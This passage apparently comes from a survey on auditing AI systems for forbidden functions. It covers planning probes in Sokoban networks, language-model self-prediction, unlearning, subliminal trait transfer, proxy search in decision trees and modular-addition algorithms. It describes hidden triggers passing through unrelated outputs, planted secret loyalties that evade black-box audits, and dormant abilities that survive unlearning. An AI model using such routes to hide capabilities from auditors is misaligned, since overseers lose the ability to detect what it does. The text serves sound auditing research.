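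For each square, the first probes read from the network's memory the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. A probe for one square uses only 32 activations. These probes did far better than similar ones given the picture of the board, so they were not simply working out the future moves themselves.

Together, the predictions for all squares form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, during which the network ran 15 times, and watched these routes change. The routes came to predict the player's later moves more accurately. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that did not work and then replaced it with a longer one. This is their evidence for the second part of the definition, and it consists of selected examples rather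 than a measured rate.

For the third part, they changed the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, in which the network normally takes the short one. They added numbers from the trained probes to the network's memory, so that the memory represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with ones that added numbers of similar size from random probes.

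| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also succeeded often, and their results varied widely, so only the difference between the columns is evidence about plans. The difference is large in most rows but fairly small for the box's route in layer 1.

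Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given extra thinking time. The behavioural and internal evidence agree here, so Guez and colleagues' thinking-time test appears to have detected a change inside the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2024 that most of the handmade levels did not require long-term planning. They tested similar probes on hard levels, where the box probe predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing the box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases. Many attempts failed because the new direction would have left the box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The same measures for the player's direction were 7.1% and 20.7%,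 so the near-perfect control that Bush and colleagues had over the player's route did not carry over to hard levels.

### How the network builds a plan

Probes can miss information or combine it in misleading ways, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan directly from DRC's memory. This memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square of the board. They inspected every channel and found many that stand for a direction. If a "right" channel is high at some square, a box or the player at that square will later move right. They classed 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold parts of the plan.

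Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The two groups differ in size, so Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a random set of 37 path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3%.

They then studied the weights that connect these channels and partly worked out how the network constructs a plan:

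1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Some weights copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Weaker weights let a route turn, so it usually continues straight unless something blocks it.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so an alternative can take over.
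5. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

This account can be used to predict how changing the weights should affect the network. DRC had trained only on 10 × 10 boards and had difficulty keeping long routes in memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, DRC solved a level on a 40 × 40 board. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks that they had trained separately. However, 21 of DRC's 96 channels remained difficult to interpret.

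Removing a network's repeated steps would not reliably enforce a rule against planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also examined a Sokoban network that has no memory and chooses each move in a single pass. A probe of all its layers predicted the directions of future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels. (The F1 score is high only when a probe finds most of the real pushes and makes few false predictions.) The plan improved from layer to layer instead of from step to step. For this network, the probe's success is evidence only that the information is present, not that the moves depend on it. Even so, an auditor could not safely use such a network as a surrogate that cannot plan.

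### What each study counts as planning

The studies can seem to contradict each other because they use the same words for different functions.

| Study | What has to be present | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | Success in new situations, learning from little data, benefit from extra thinking time | Behavioural |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Explicit search while playing, which their networks lack | Structural |
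| Jenner and colleagues | Internal representations of future moves that affect the current move | Structural |
| Bush and colleagues | Plans that the agent forms, evaluates and acts on | Structural |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | For a plan: future actions that a simple model can read and change. For search: several plans, compared by their predicted outcomes | Structural |

Leela's network looks ahead by Jenner and colleagues' definition, but they did not establish that it searches. It may therefore not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires search. Ruoss and colleagues call their network searchless, meaning only that no program around it tries out sequences of moves, so it could still look ahead internally.

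The disagreement about Sokoban is more substantial. Bush and colleagues think the network's method resembles a search from both ends that develops many routes at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that DRC does not search, because they could not find a value attached to each plan and the thinking steps a level needed did not match the work of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Their 2025 account narrows the dispute by showing that the network discards blocked routes and lets stronger routes suppress weaker ones. This plausibly counts as evaluating plans, but the competition is between pieces of routes and need not involve predicting the outcomes of complete plans and choosing the best.

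For DRC, behaviour and internals support the same conclusion about planning in the broad sense. For the Sokoban network without a memory, they support different conclusions. Its activations predict moves far in advance, but it fails Guez and colleagues' thinking-time test. Extra time cannot help it because it computes each move afresh from the same board. An auditor who relied on that test alone would clear the network. If the rule forbids any internal plan that affects the moves, the auditor would have to change the plan inside the network and see whether the moves change too.

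## Testing language models with models trained on their outputs

Researchers can say what a plan in Sokoban consists of, so they know what to look for. Language models raise vaguer questions, such as whether a model has information about itself that nobody could learn from its outputs. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour.

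### Self-prediction and outside observation

The questions were hypothetical. For example, a model might have to predict whether it would give an even or an odd number if someone asked it to continue the sequence 1, 4, 6. The right answer depends on what the model does when it actually receives the sequence, so a model that would continue with 2 should predict "even", whether or not 2 is a sensible continuation. Other questions asked for the second character of a sentence completion, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

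The experiment had three steps:

1. Record the model's behaviour on six sets of tasks, and *fine-tune* the model (train it further) on about 30,000 questions about that behaviour.
2. Fine-tune a second model, the observer, on the same number and mix of questions about the first model.
3. Test both on the first model's behaviour in six other sets of tasks.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Observer | Observer's accuracy |
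|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | GPT-4o | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% |

GPT-4 also predicted itself better than its observers did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy when observing Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The advantage was absent before fine-tuning, when GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy and Llama with 26.4%, roughly what one gets by always naming the most common answer.

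Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

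The successes were limited to short, simple outputs. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and fine-tuning brought no consistent improvement on more distant tests of self-knowledge. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that the advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

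### Whether the advantage shows self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, which ruled out the possibility that one model is just the better predictor. The tests did not rule out that every model best predicts the models that resemble it, and a model such as Llama resembles itself most.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this resemblance in 21 openly available models. For pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, they measured the difference between the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, and also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting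 weights.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiments on grammar and word prediction. The more alike two models were, the better one's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond the effect of similarity. A model's stated preferences also agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of about 0.25 (0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 perfect agreement).

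These results conflict less than they seem. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to report on themselves, and without fine-tuning Binder and colleagues found little self-knowledge either. The comparison with near-twins may also be too strict a test of the mechanism Binder and colleagues suspect, *self-simulation*, in which a model internally works out the answer it would give and then reads off a property of that answer. A near-twin that did the same would arrive at nearly the same answer, so it would predict the model almost as well as the model predicts itself. Both would still have information that a very different observer lacks. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against a special faculty of self-inspection than against self-simulation.

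Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even if models simulate themselves, this would not amount to introspection in a strong sense. They require both *privileged access*, meaning that a report depends on internal states in a way the input alone cannot explain, and a representation that is *about* those states. Reports alone cannot establish the second condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could be right every time without representing its own states as such. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the self-prediction results as evidence that models are good at modelling themselves, not that they are aware of their own processing. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

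*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a comparison that separates self-access from resemblance more clearly. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. The same model and other models also judge the sentence as outsiders, seeing only the prompt and the text. If the model does no better as author than as outsider, it has used clues in the text that anyone could use.

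### The observer as a surrogate

Binder and colleagues' experiment adapts the surrogate test to a function that is hard to describe in advance, namely whatever a model draws on beyond the record of its past answers. The observer serves as the surrogate without the function and represents everything that can be learned from outside observation. The model itself serves as the surrogate with the function. For Llama, the gap in accuracy between the two is 16.7 points, or 13.3 points if we use the accuracy at which the observer, GPT-4o, levelled off.

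GPT-4o is an imperfect stand-in for all possible observers. Its accuracy stopped rising, but the training procedure may have been the limit, as it was for the image classifiers that Stanton and colleagues trained, which failed to copy teachers of identical design. Comparing Llama with GPT-4o also breaks the rule that two surrogates should differ in only one input, since the models differ in size, design and training text. A model nearly identical to Llama would be a better match, but if self-simulation is the mechanism, that model may have the function too.

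The inference is stronger when the observer succeeds. On the task about hints, GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did, so predicting it that accurately does not require access to Llama's internals.

Singh and colleagues applied the same logic to an earlier claim of introspection. Ji-An and colleagues had computed labels from Llama's activations and found that Llama could learn to predict them from a few examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the numerical codes of the input words, before any layer of the model had processed them, and these classifiers did as well as Llama or better. When the researchers instead computed the labels in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label, so Llama had probably been picking up the meaning of the sentences.

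### Functions that ordinary outputs never show

An observer can learn only from what a model does. A *dormant* function is one that a model could perform but never shows in its ordinary outputs. Developers create dormant functions when they try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by *unlearning*, which trains the model to stop using that knowledge. A little further training often brings the knowledge back.

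Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built a clear case of this. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a clean model of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the clean model's output probabilities on both languages:

- One student started from the weights of the bilingual model.
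- The other started from random weights.

Both students came to match the clean model almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then trained the students and the clean model on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded each model's fastest learning. The student that started from the bilingual model recovered Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the clean model, which had never been trained on Korean. The same happened in a second experiment, where the suppressed ability was multiplication and division.

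The student that started bilingual and the clean model are a real example of two systems with almost the same outputs but different abilities. Surrogates trained on either one would receive nearly the same data, so an auditor could not use the fidelity gap to distinguish the two systems, however many queries they made.

In practice, developers have no clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three existing unlearning methods to models that had the unwanted ability, then trained randomly initialised students on the unlearned models' outputs. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, the best method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the problems it was supposed to forget. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the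 resulting student was less resistant to relearning.

They also tried students that started part of the way between the unlearned model and random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the unlearned model) to 1 (noise alone). Larger values of $\alpha$ made students slower to relearn the ability but costlier to train. In the language experiment the relationship was roughly linear, which suggests that a student loses a dormant function gradually, as training has to rebuild more of the network.

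The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues used the method with $\alpha = 0.25$ to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters. The students resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone unlearning, but they scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text they used for copying, about 0.015% of the original training data.

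### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

Lee and colleagues' student models did not acquire their teacher's hidden ability. But in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, students pick up a hidden trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher then fine-tunes a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and asks for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

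The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, removed anything related to spelling or counting, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the answers. The student's counting accuracy rose to 59.8%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

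Another experiment used teachers trained to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none of the others, although neither the condition nor the behaviour appeared in the students' training data. So if an auditor removed every record related to pregnancy before training a surrogate, the surrogate might still learn some of what the target system does with pregnancy.

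Most of these effects are fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At the best setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An auditor who checks a surrogate for a function therefore has to use the same prompts as in training, or the function may be dormant in the surrogate too.

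Nief and colleagues attribute the whole effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it in a small model, Pythia-160M, with all weights trained. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect in general, though it may be in the models Nief and colleagues used.

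### The condition on starting weights

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The letter-counting experiment gave the same result. A student built from a different base model, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

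Cloud and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for why shared starting weights help. A simple version of it considers one small training step. Let the teacher and student share the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training have moved its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how much each output changes with each weight at $\theta_0$, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs on these inputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student reduces the squared difference with step size $\eta$, its weights change by $s = \eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

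$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and they move partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs the student is trained on. This holds even if the teacher learned about owls and the student sees only numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the student has a different $J$ and the inequality no longer follows.

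*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantees only the first step, because later steps begin from weights that the student and teacher no longer share. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence, from networks that read handwritten digits, that the alignment can last beyond the first step.

The theory shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for a small transfer, but not that they are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are necessary, because only a student with the same internal structure can trace a shift in the numbers back to the bias that caused it. Tang and colleagues tested this with many small models and found a weaker transfer without shared starting weights. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than any control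 student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical gain in probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
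| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is too common to be chance. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 students exceeded every control, while randomly reshuffling the results would rarely produce more than 586 such students. The gains were usually small, but the largest in that group was 61.1 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

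The effect may come partly from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia when teacher and student were the same model, and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The teacher's probabilities can also pass the trait to students openly. A teacher with a preference for bears gives animal words higher probability even in text without animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. Training on probabilities makes surrogates more faithful, but auditors who do so should remove words related to the forbidden function from the probabilities as well as from the text.

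### What the two results imply for surrogates

Copying removes a hidden ability in one line of work and transmits a hidden trait in the other. The starting weights explain most of the difference, since Lee and colleagues' successful students started from random weights unrelated to their teachers'. The teachers also differed. Those in the subliminal learning experiments readily showed their trait when prompted for it, while Lee and colleagues' teachers either lacked the ability or had been trained to suppress it. None of these experiments shows whether a *suppressed* function can pass through unrelated outputs.

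Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer when teacher and student did not share weights, but this may not be a problem for a randomly initialised surrogate. Their students were already trained models that had learned what a bear is and only had to favour it. In one set of experiments, students taken from a very early stage of training acquired almost nothing, even from strong teachers. A surrogate trains past that stage, though, so it might become receptive later.

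| Surrogate starts from | Likely result | Use in a surrogate test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Learns functions that the outputs show, and leaves suppressed ones behind | Best choice for a surrogate without the function |
| An unrelated trained model | Usually acquires little from unrelated outputs, but may know the function already | Needs a separate check |
| The target system's base model | May acquire the function from unrelated outputs | Unsafe as a surrogate without the function |
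| The target system's own weights | Keeps dormant functions | Unsafe as a surrogate without the function |

An auditor could easily make the third choice by accident. If a retailer builds its advertising system on a popular open model, an auditor may well fine-tune the same model as a surrogate, because it is good and free. The surrogate meant to lack the function might then acquire it, which would shrink the fidelity gap and let the retailer pass. Models may also be mislabelled. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models labelled as having different starting weights actually shared them.

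The same weakness might serve as a test. An auditor could fine-tune one copy of the base model on the target's answers to unrelated questions and another on the base model's own answers, then check both for the forbidden function. In the letter-counting experiment, the two copies differ by 33 points. Such a gap would be good evidence that the target contains the function, because the training data leave few other explanations. Transfer often fails, however, so finding no gap would do little to show that the function is absent. Nobody has tried this method in an audit. If the target performs the function openly, it is easier to test the target directly.

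A randomly initialised student could also help to reveal dormant functions. It behaves like the target but should lack whatever the target's outputs never show, so it can serve as a baseline. Let $P_k(M)$ be how well model $M$ performs the function after $k$ steps of training on it. The auditor trains both models on the function and calculates

$$D_k = P_k(\text{target}) - P_k(\text{student}).$$

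If $D_k$ starts near zero and quickly becomes large, the target probably had the function already. Lee and colleagues designed their experiments for another purpose, but the results include both a positive and a negative control. Unlearned models, which still had the ability, relearned it much faster than their students did. The clean model, which had never had it, learned it at nearly the same speed as its student. Those models were small, and the students had plenty of data. A student that copies a large commercial model from a limited number of queries would be worse than the target at everything, and would therefore learn more slowly even if the target lacked the function. Training both models on a harmless new skill would show how much of the difference comes from the student's general weakness.

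### Three definitions of a capability

Whether the student that started bilingual "can" write Korean depends on how an auditor defines a capability. The definition can be based on a model's ordinary behaviour, its behaviour after further training, or its internal structure.

Under the definition based on ordinary behaviour, the student cannot write Korean. This definition requires only query access, but it always misses dormant functions and easily misses those that appear only under rare conditions. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that conversational audits did not reliably detect a planted loyalty, although they did somewhat better when the auditor knew whom the loyalty served.

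Under the definition by further training, the student can write Korean because it learns the language much faster than a model that never learned it before. The comparison is necessary because almost any model would eventually learn some Korean. This is the right definition when other people will be able to train the system, for example after a company publishes its weights. Applying it requires more than query access, but not necessarily the weights. Binder and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells. The definition's main weakness is that a model may learn a function quickly because it has a related one. For example, a model that is good at addition may learn multiplication quickly without having been able to multiply before. The definition can also miss a function if the auditor's training examples don't use it, or if the developer has made the model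 resistant to relearning without removing the function.

Under the structural definition, a model still has the Korean function if its weights contain the machinery for it. This definition could settle cases where fast relearning is ambiguous, but the auditor needs access to the model's internals and has to know what the machinery looks like. A search for one familiar mechanism would miss a model that performs the same function with a different one, and it might flag parts that no longer affect any output.

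## Checking the verdict against the system's internals

Even a clear fidelity gap does not show which part of the retailer's program depends on pregnancy, or whether that part tracks pregnancy itself or only age. The auditor should ask for internal access when the rule forbids inferring pregnancy regardless of the inference's effect, because a program can make the inference without revealing it in its behaviour. Access also helps when neither surrogate matches the system. If the rule concerns only who receives the advertisement, and the gap persists after the auditor gives both surrogates the obvious correlated quantities, internal access mostly helps explain the gap.

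The auditor looks inside the program for an intermediate value that matches the forbidden function's result and that changes the output when altered. A pregnancy score that the program never uses meets only the first condition, and a count of coupons used may meet only the second. The Sokoban researchers tested both conditions when they read a planned route from a network's memory and then changed it. Datta and colleagues turned the two conditions into an algorithm for checking programs that a person can read.

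### Searching a small decision tree

Suppose the retailer's program sends the baby advertisement to everyone who bought both vitamins and lotion, and to all other customers who use coupons. Half of the customers bought vitamins, half bought lotion and half use coupons, independently of each other. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the customers who bought both products are pregnant and nobody else is.

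The algorithm takes the program's text and a set of customer records that include pregnancy status, and works as follows:

1. List every piece of the program that computes something. If a piece occurs in several places, try every combination of those places.
2. Measure each piece's association with pregnancy.
3. Measure its influence, the chance that replacing its value with another random customer's changes the output.
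4. Return the pieces that reach both thresholds.

| Piece | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bought vitamins | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Bought lotion | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Bought vitamins and lotion | 1 | 0.19 |
| Uses coupons | 0 | 0.38 |
| Whole program | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The influence of the third piece is 3/16, because a redraw changes its value with probability 3/8 and the change affects the advertisement only for the half of customers who don't use coupons. With thresholds of 0.5 for association and 0.1 for influence, the algorithm returns only this piece. Neither product alone indicates pregnancy, and the program's final output is only weakly associated with it.

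Datta and colleagues proved that the algorithm returns exactly those listed pieces that reach both thresholds. With real records, however, the two measures are estimates. Influence compares pairs of customers, and 48,000 records form over two billion pairs, so the algorithm samples them. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 random pairs are enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A large program will also contain pieces that match the protected information by chance, so the auditor should confirm each finding on records held back from the search.

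### What the search found in trained models

Datta and colleagues imagined a financial company that wants to find high-income customers without inferring whether they are married. They trained a decision tree on the UCI Adult data, about 48,000 records from the American census, and left out marital status. The algorithm found a strong proxy in the relationship field, which is a more detailed version of marital status.

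They then removed that field and retrained the tree. Its predictions now had a low association with marital status, but one piece of the new tree still had an association with marital status and an influence on the predictions of about 0.1 each. That piece checked whether a person was 31 or younger, was of one particular sex, and had a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. In an evenly divided population, a yes-or-no flag with that association would be right about 75% of the time, so this proxy was much weaker than the original. Removing the field had not eliminated the inference, because the retrained tree still made part of it from other fields.

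A piece of a program can also be more closely associated with protected information than the whole. In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues analysed the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an American court case about the exam results of 118 firefighters. The rule applied one pass mark to candidates for lieutenant and another to candidates for captain. Its association with race was 0.044 overall, but 0.051 and 0.060 for its two branches. The differences are small, but an auditor who measured only the final decisions would have missed them.

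Not every proxy that the algorithm found was objectionable. In a model that predicted which pupils would get poor grades, low study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues considered this use appropriate because study time is plainly relevant to grades. In a model for targeting contraceptive advertisements in Indonesia, education level was a proxy for religion, and they considered that use potentially concerning.

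### Planted proxies and the cost of repair

To check the algorithm against known cases, Datta and colleagues trained one decision tree to predict pupils' grades and another to predict their alcohol use. They inserted the second tree at random positions in the first, and the algorithm found it every time. Their theorem already guaranteed this result, so the experiment mainly checks that the software works. It provides little evidence about proxies missing from the algorithm's list of pieces.

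They used the planted proxies to measure how much repair reduces accuracy. The repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries this on the offending piece, on each smaller piece within it and, if the piece is a condition, on each branch that depends on it. It keeps the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing association or influence below its threshold, and repeats this until no violation remains. The process must end because each replacement makes the program smaller.

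The share of pupils for whom the repaired and original trees agreed fell linearly as the influence of the planted proxy rose. Some repairs did not reduce agreement because they removed useless branches that training had left in the tree. This agreement is the same measure as fidelity, so a repaired program can serve as a surrogate that lacks the function but shares nearly everything else with the original.

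However, meeting the thresholds does not always remove the dependence. Two repairs to the small tree above each meet the thresholds and leave the decision unchanged for 87.5% of customers. One replaces "bought vitamins and lotion" with "no", so only coupon users get the advertisement. The other replaces "bought vitamins" with "yes", so buying lotion is enough to get the advertisement, and every pregnant customer still gets it.

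Rerunning the surrogate test would reveal the difference. Suppose coupon use is the only permitted information. The fidelity gap is 12.5 points for the original program and zero after the first repair. After the second it is still 12.5 points, because lotion purchases are correlated with pregnancy. Nobody has yet combined the two methods in this way, but repeating the surrogate test seems a sensible check on any repair. Datta and colleagues report something similar in a loan model, where their algorithm kept a condition that largely encoded gender but reduced its influence by replacing a later test on education.

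### Limits of the search

The algorithm needs a program written in a simple language of arithmetic, logic and if-then rules, which can express decision trees, random forests and linear formulas. The search also needs a cooperative owner, because its result still depends on how the program is written. If the small tree tested for vitamins and lotion separately, it would give the same outputs, but no piece of it would have an association above 0.21.

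The algorithm will also miss any association that exists in the real world but not in the auditor's data, and the people who judge its findings can't correct the omission. Few stores record pregnancy, for example, so the auditor may have to infer it before running the search. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that an auditor infers protected information to prevent its misuse, while a retailer infers it to sell nappies.

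Weak proxies spread over many terms are also hard to detect, because each may have too little influence to reach the threshold even though their combined influence is large. An algorithm could examine groups of terms, but a linear formula with 90 terms has about $10^{27}$ such groups. The proxy search that Yeom and colleagues developed for linear formulas avoids listing the groups, and it took less than a second on their data.

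Yeom and colleagues also developed an approximate version of that search because the exact one sometimes stopped early. The approximate version never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms because it overestimates influence, by a factor of three to four in their copy of the Chicago police score. They also let the auditor exempt one input. After they exempted gang membership, every remaining piece of the Chicago formula had an association with race below 0.033, so much of the weak proxy use came from that input.

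### Neural networks have no labelled parts

A decision tree has explicit parts, but a neural network consists of layers of numbers that programmers don't label. Researchers have to decide whether a part is a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a weighted combination of neurons. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ possible groups of neurons and infinitely many weighted combinations. An inference of pregnancy might be spread over many neurons, each of which also has other functions.

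Datta and colleagues note that writing the network out in the simple language is possible but would produce prohibitively large programs, and they expect such networks to need new kinds of abstraction. The Sokoban researchers could look for a plan square by square, but an auditor has no comparable guide to where a language model or an advertising network would store an estimate of pregnancy.

### The same sums by different algorithms

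Trained networks can also do the same task by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that add numbers as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, but with 59 hours instead of 12. In the networks they describe in most detail, training had placed the numbers around circles.

One method, called the Clock, adds the two numbers' angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of the two points. The other method, called the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 1 o'clock, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, at half the answer's angle. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, which requires absolute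 values but no multiplication.

Each method gives every possible answer $c$ a score and chooses the highest. For numbers $a$ and $b$ on a single circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. The extra factor in the Pizza doesn't depend on $c$, so unless it is zero, the same answer wins. It does affect how high the winning score is. If neighbouring numbers sit next to each other on the circle, the correct answer's score is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal but only about 0.03 when they are 29 apart. The midpoint is then so close to the centre that it is hard to tell which line it is on. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

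If two such networks always added correctly, an auditor could tell them apart by their raw scores but not by their chosen answers. Zhong and colleagues divided the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ by its variation among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. They also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each number's internal representation, which requires internal access. The similarity was 99% for the Pizza and 33% for the Clock.

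One of their checks closely resembles a surrogate test. They restricted the Pizza network to one circle at a time and tried to reproduce its scores with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas differ only in the extra factor, so the 24-point gap is good evidence that the network's scores contain it. An auditor might therefore ask for raw scores before asking for the weights, since raw scores can reveal differences in method that don't show in the final answers.

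The Clock network was a standard one-layer transformer. The Pizza network had a restricted form of attention that could not multiply its inputs. Small changes in design or starting weights could switch networks from one method to the other, and some networks used more complicated methods or several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once. A surrogate could therefore learn to copy every answer of a Clock network while using the Pizza method.

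### Whether the two algorithms are really different

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that the remainders from dividing by 3 and by 5 together identify any whole number below 15. If dividing by 3 leaves 2, the number is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If dividing by 5 leaves 3, it is 3, 8 or 13. Only 8 meets both conditions.

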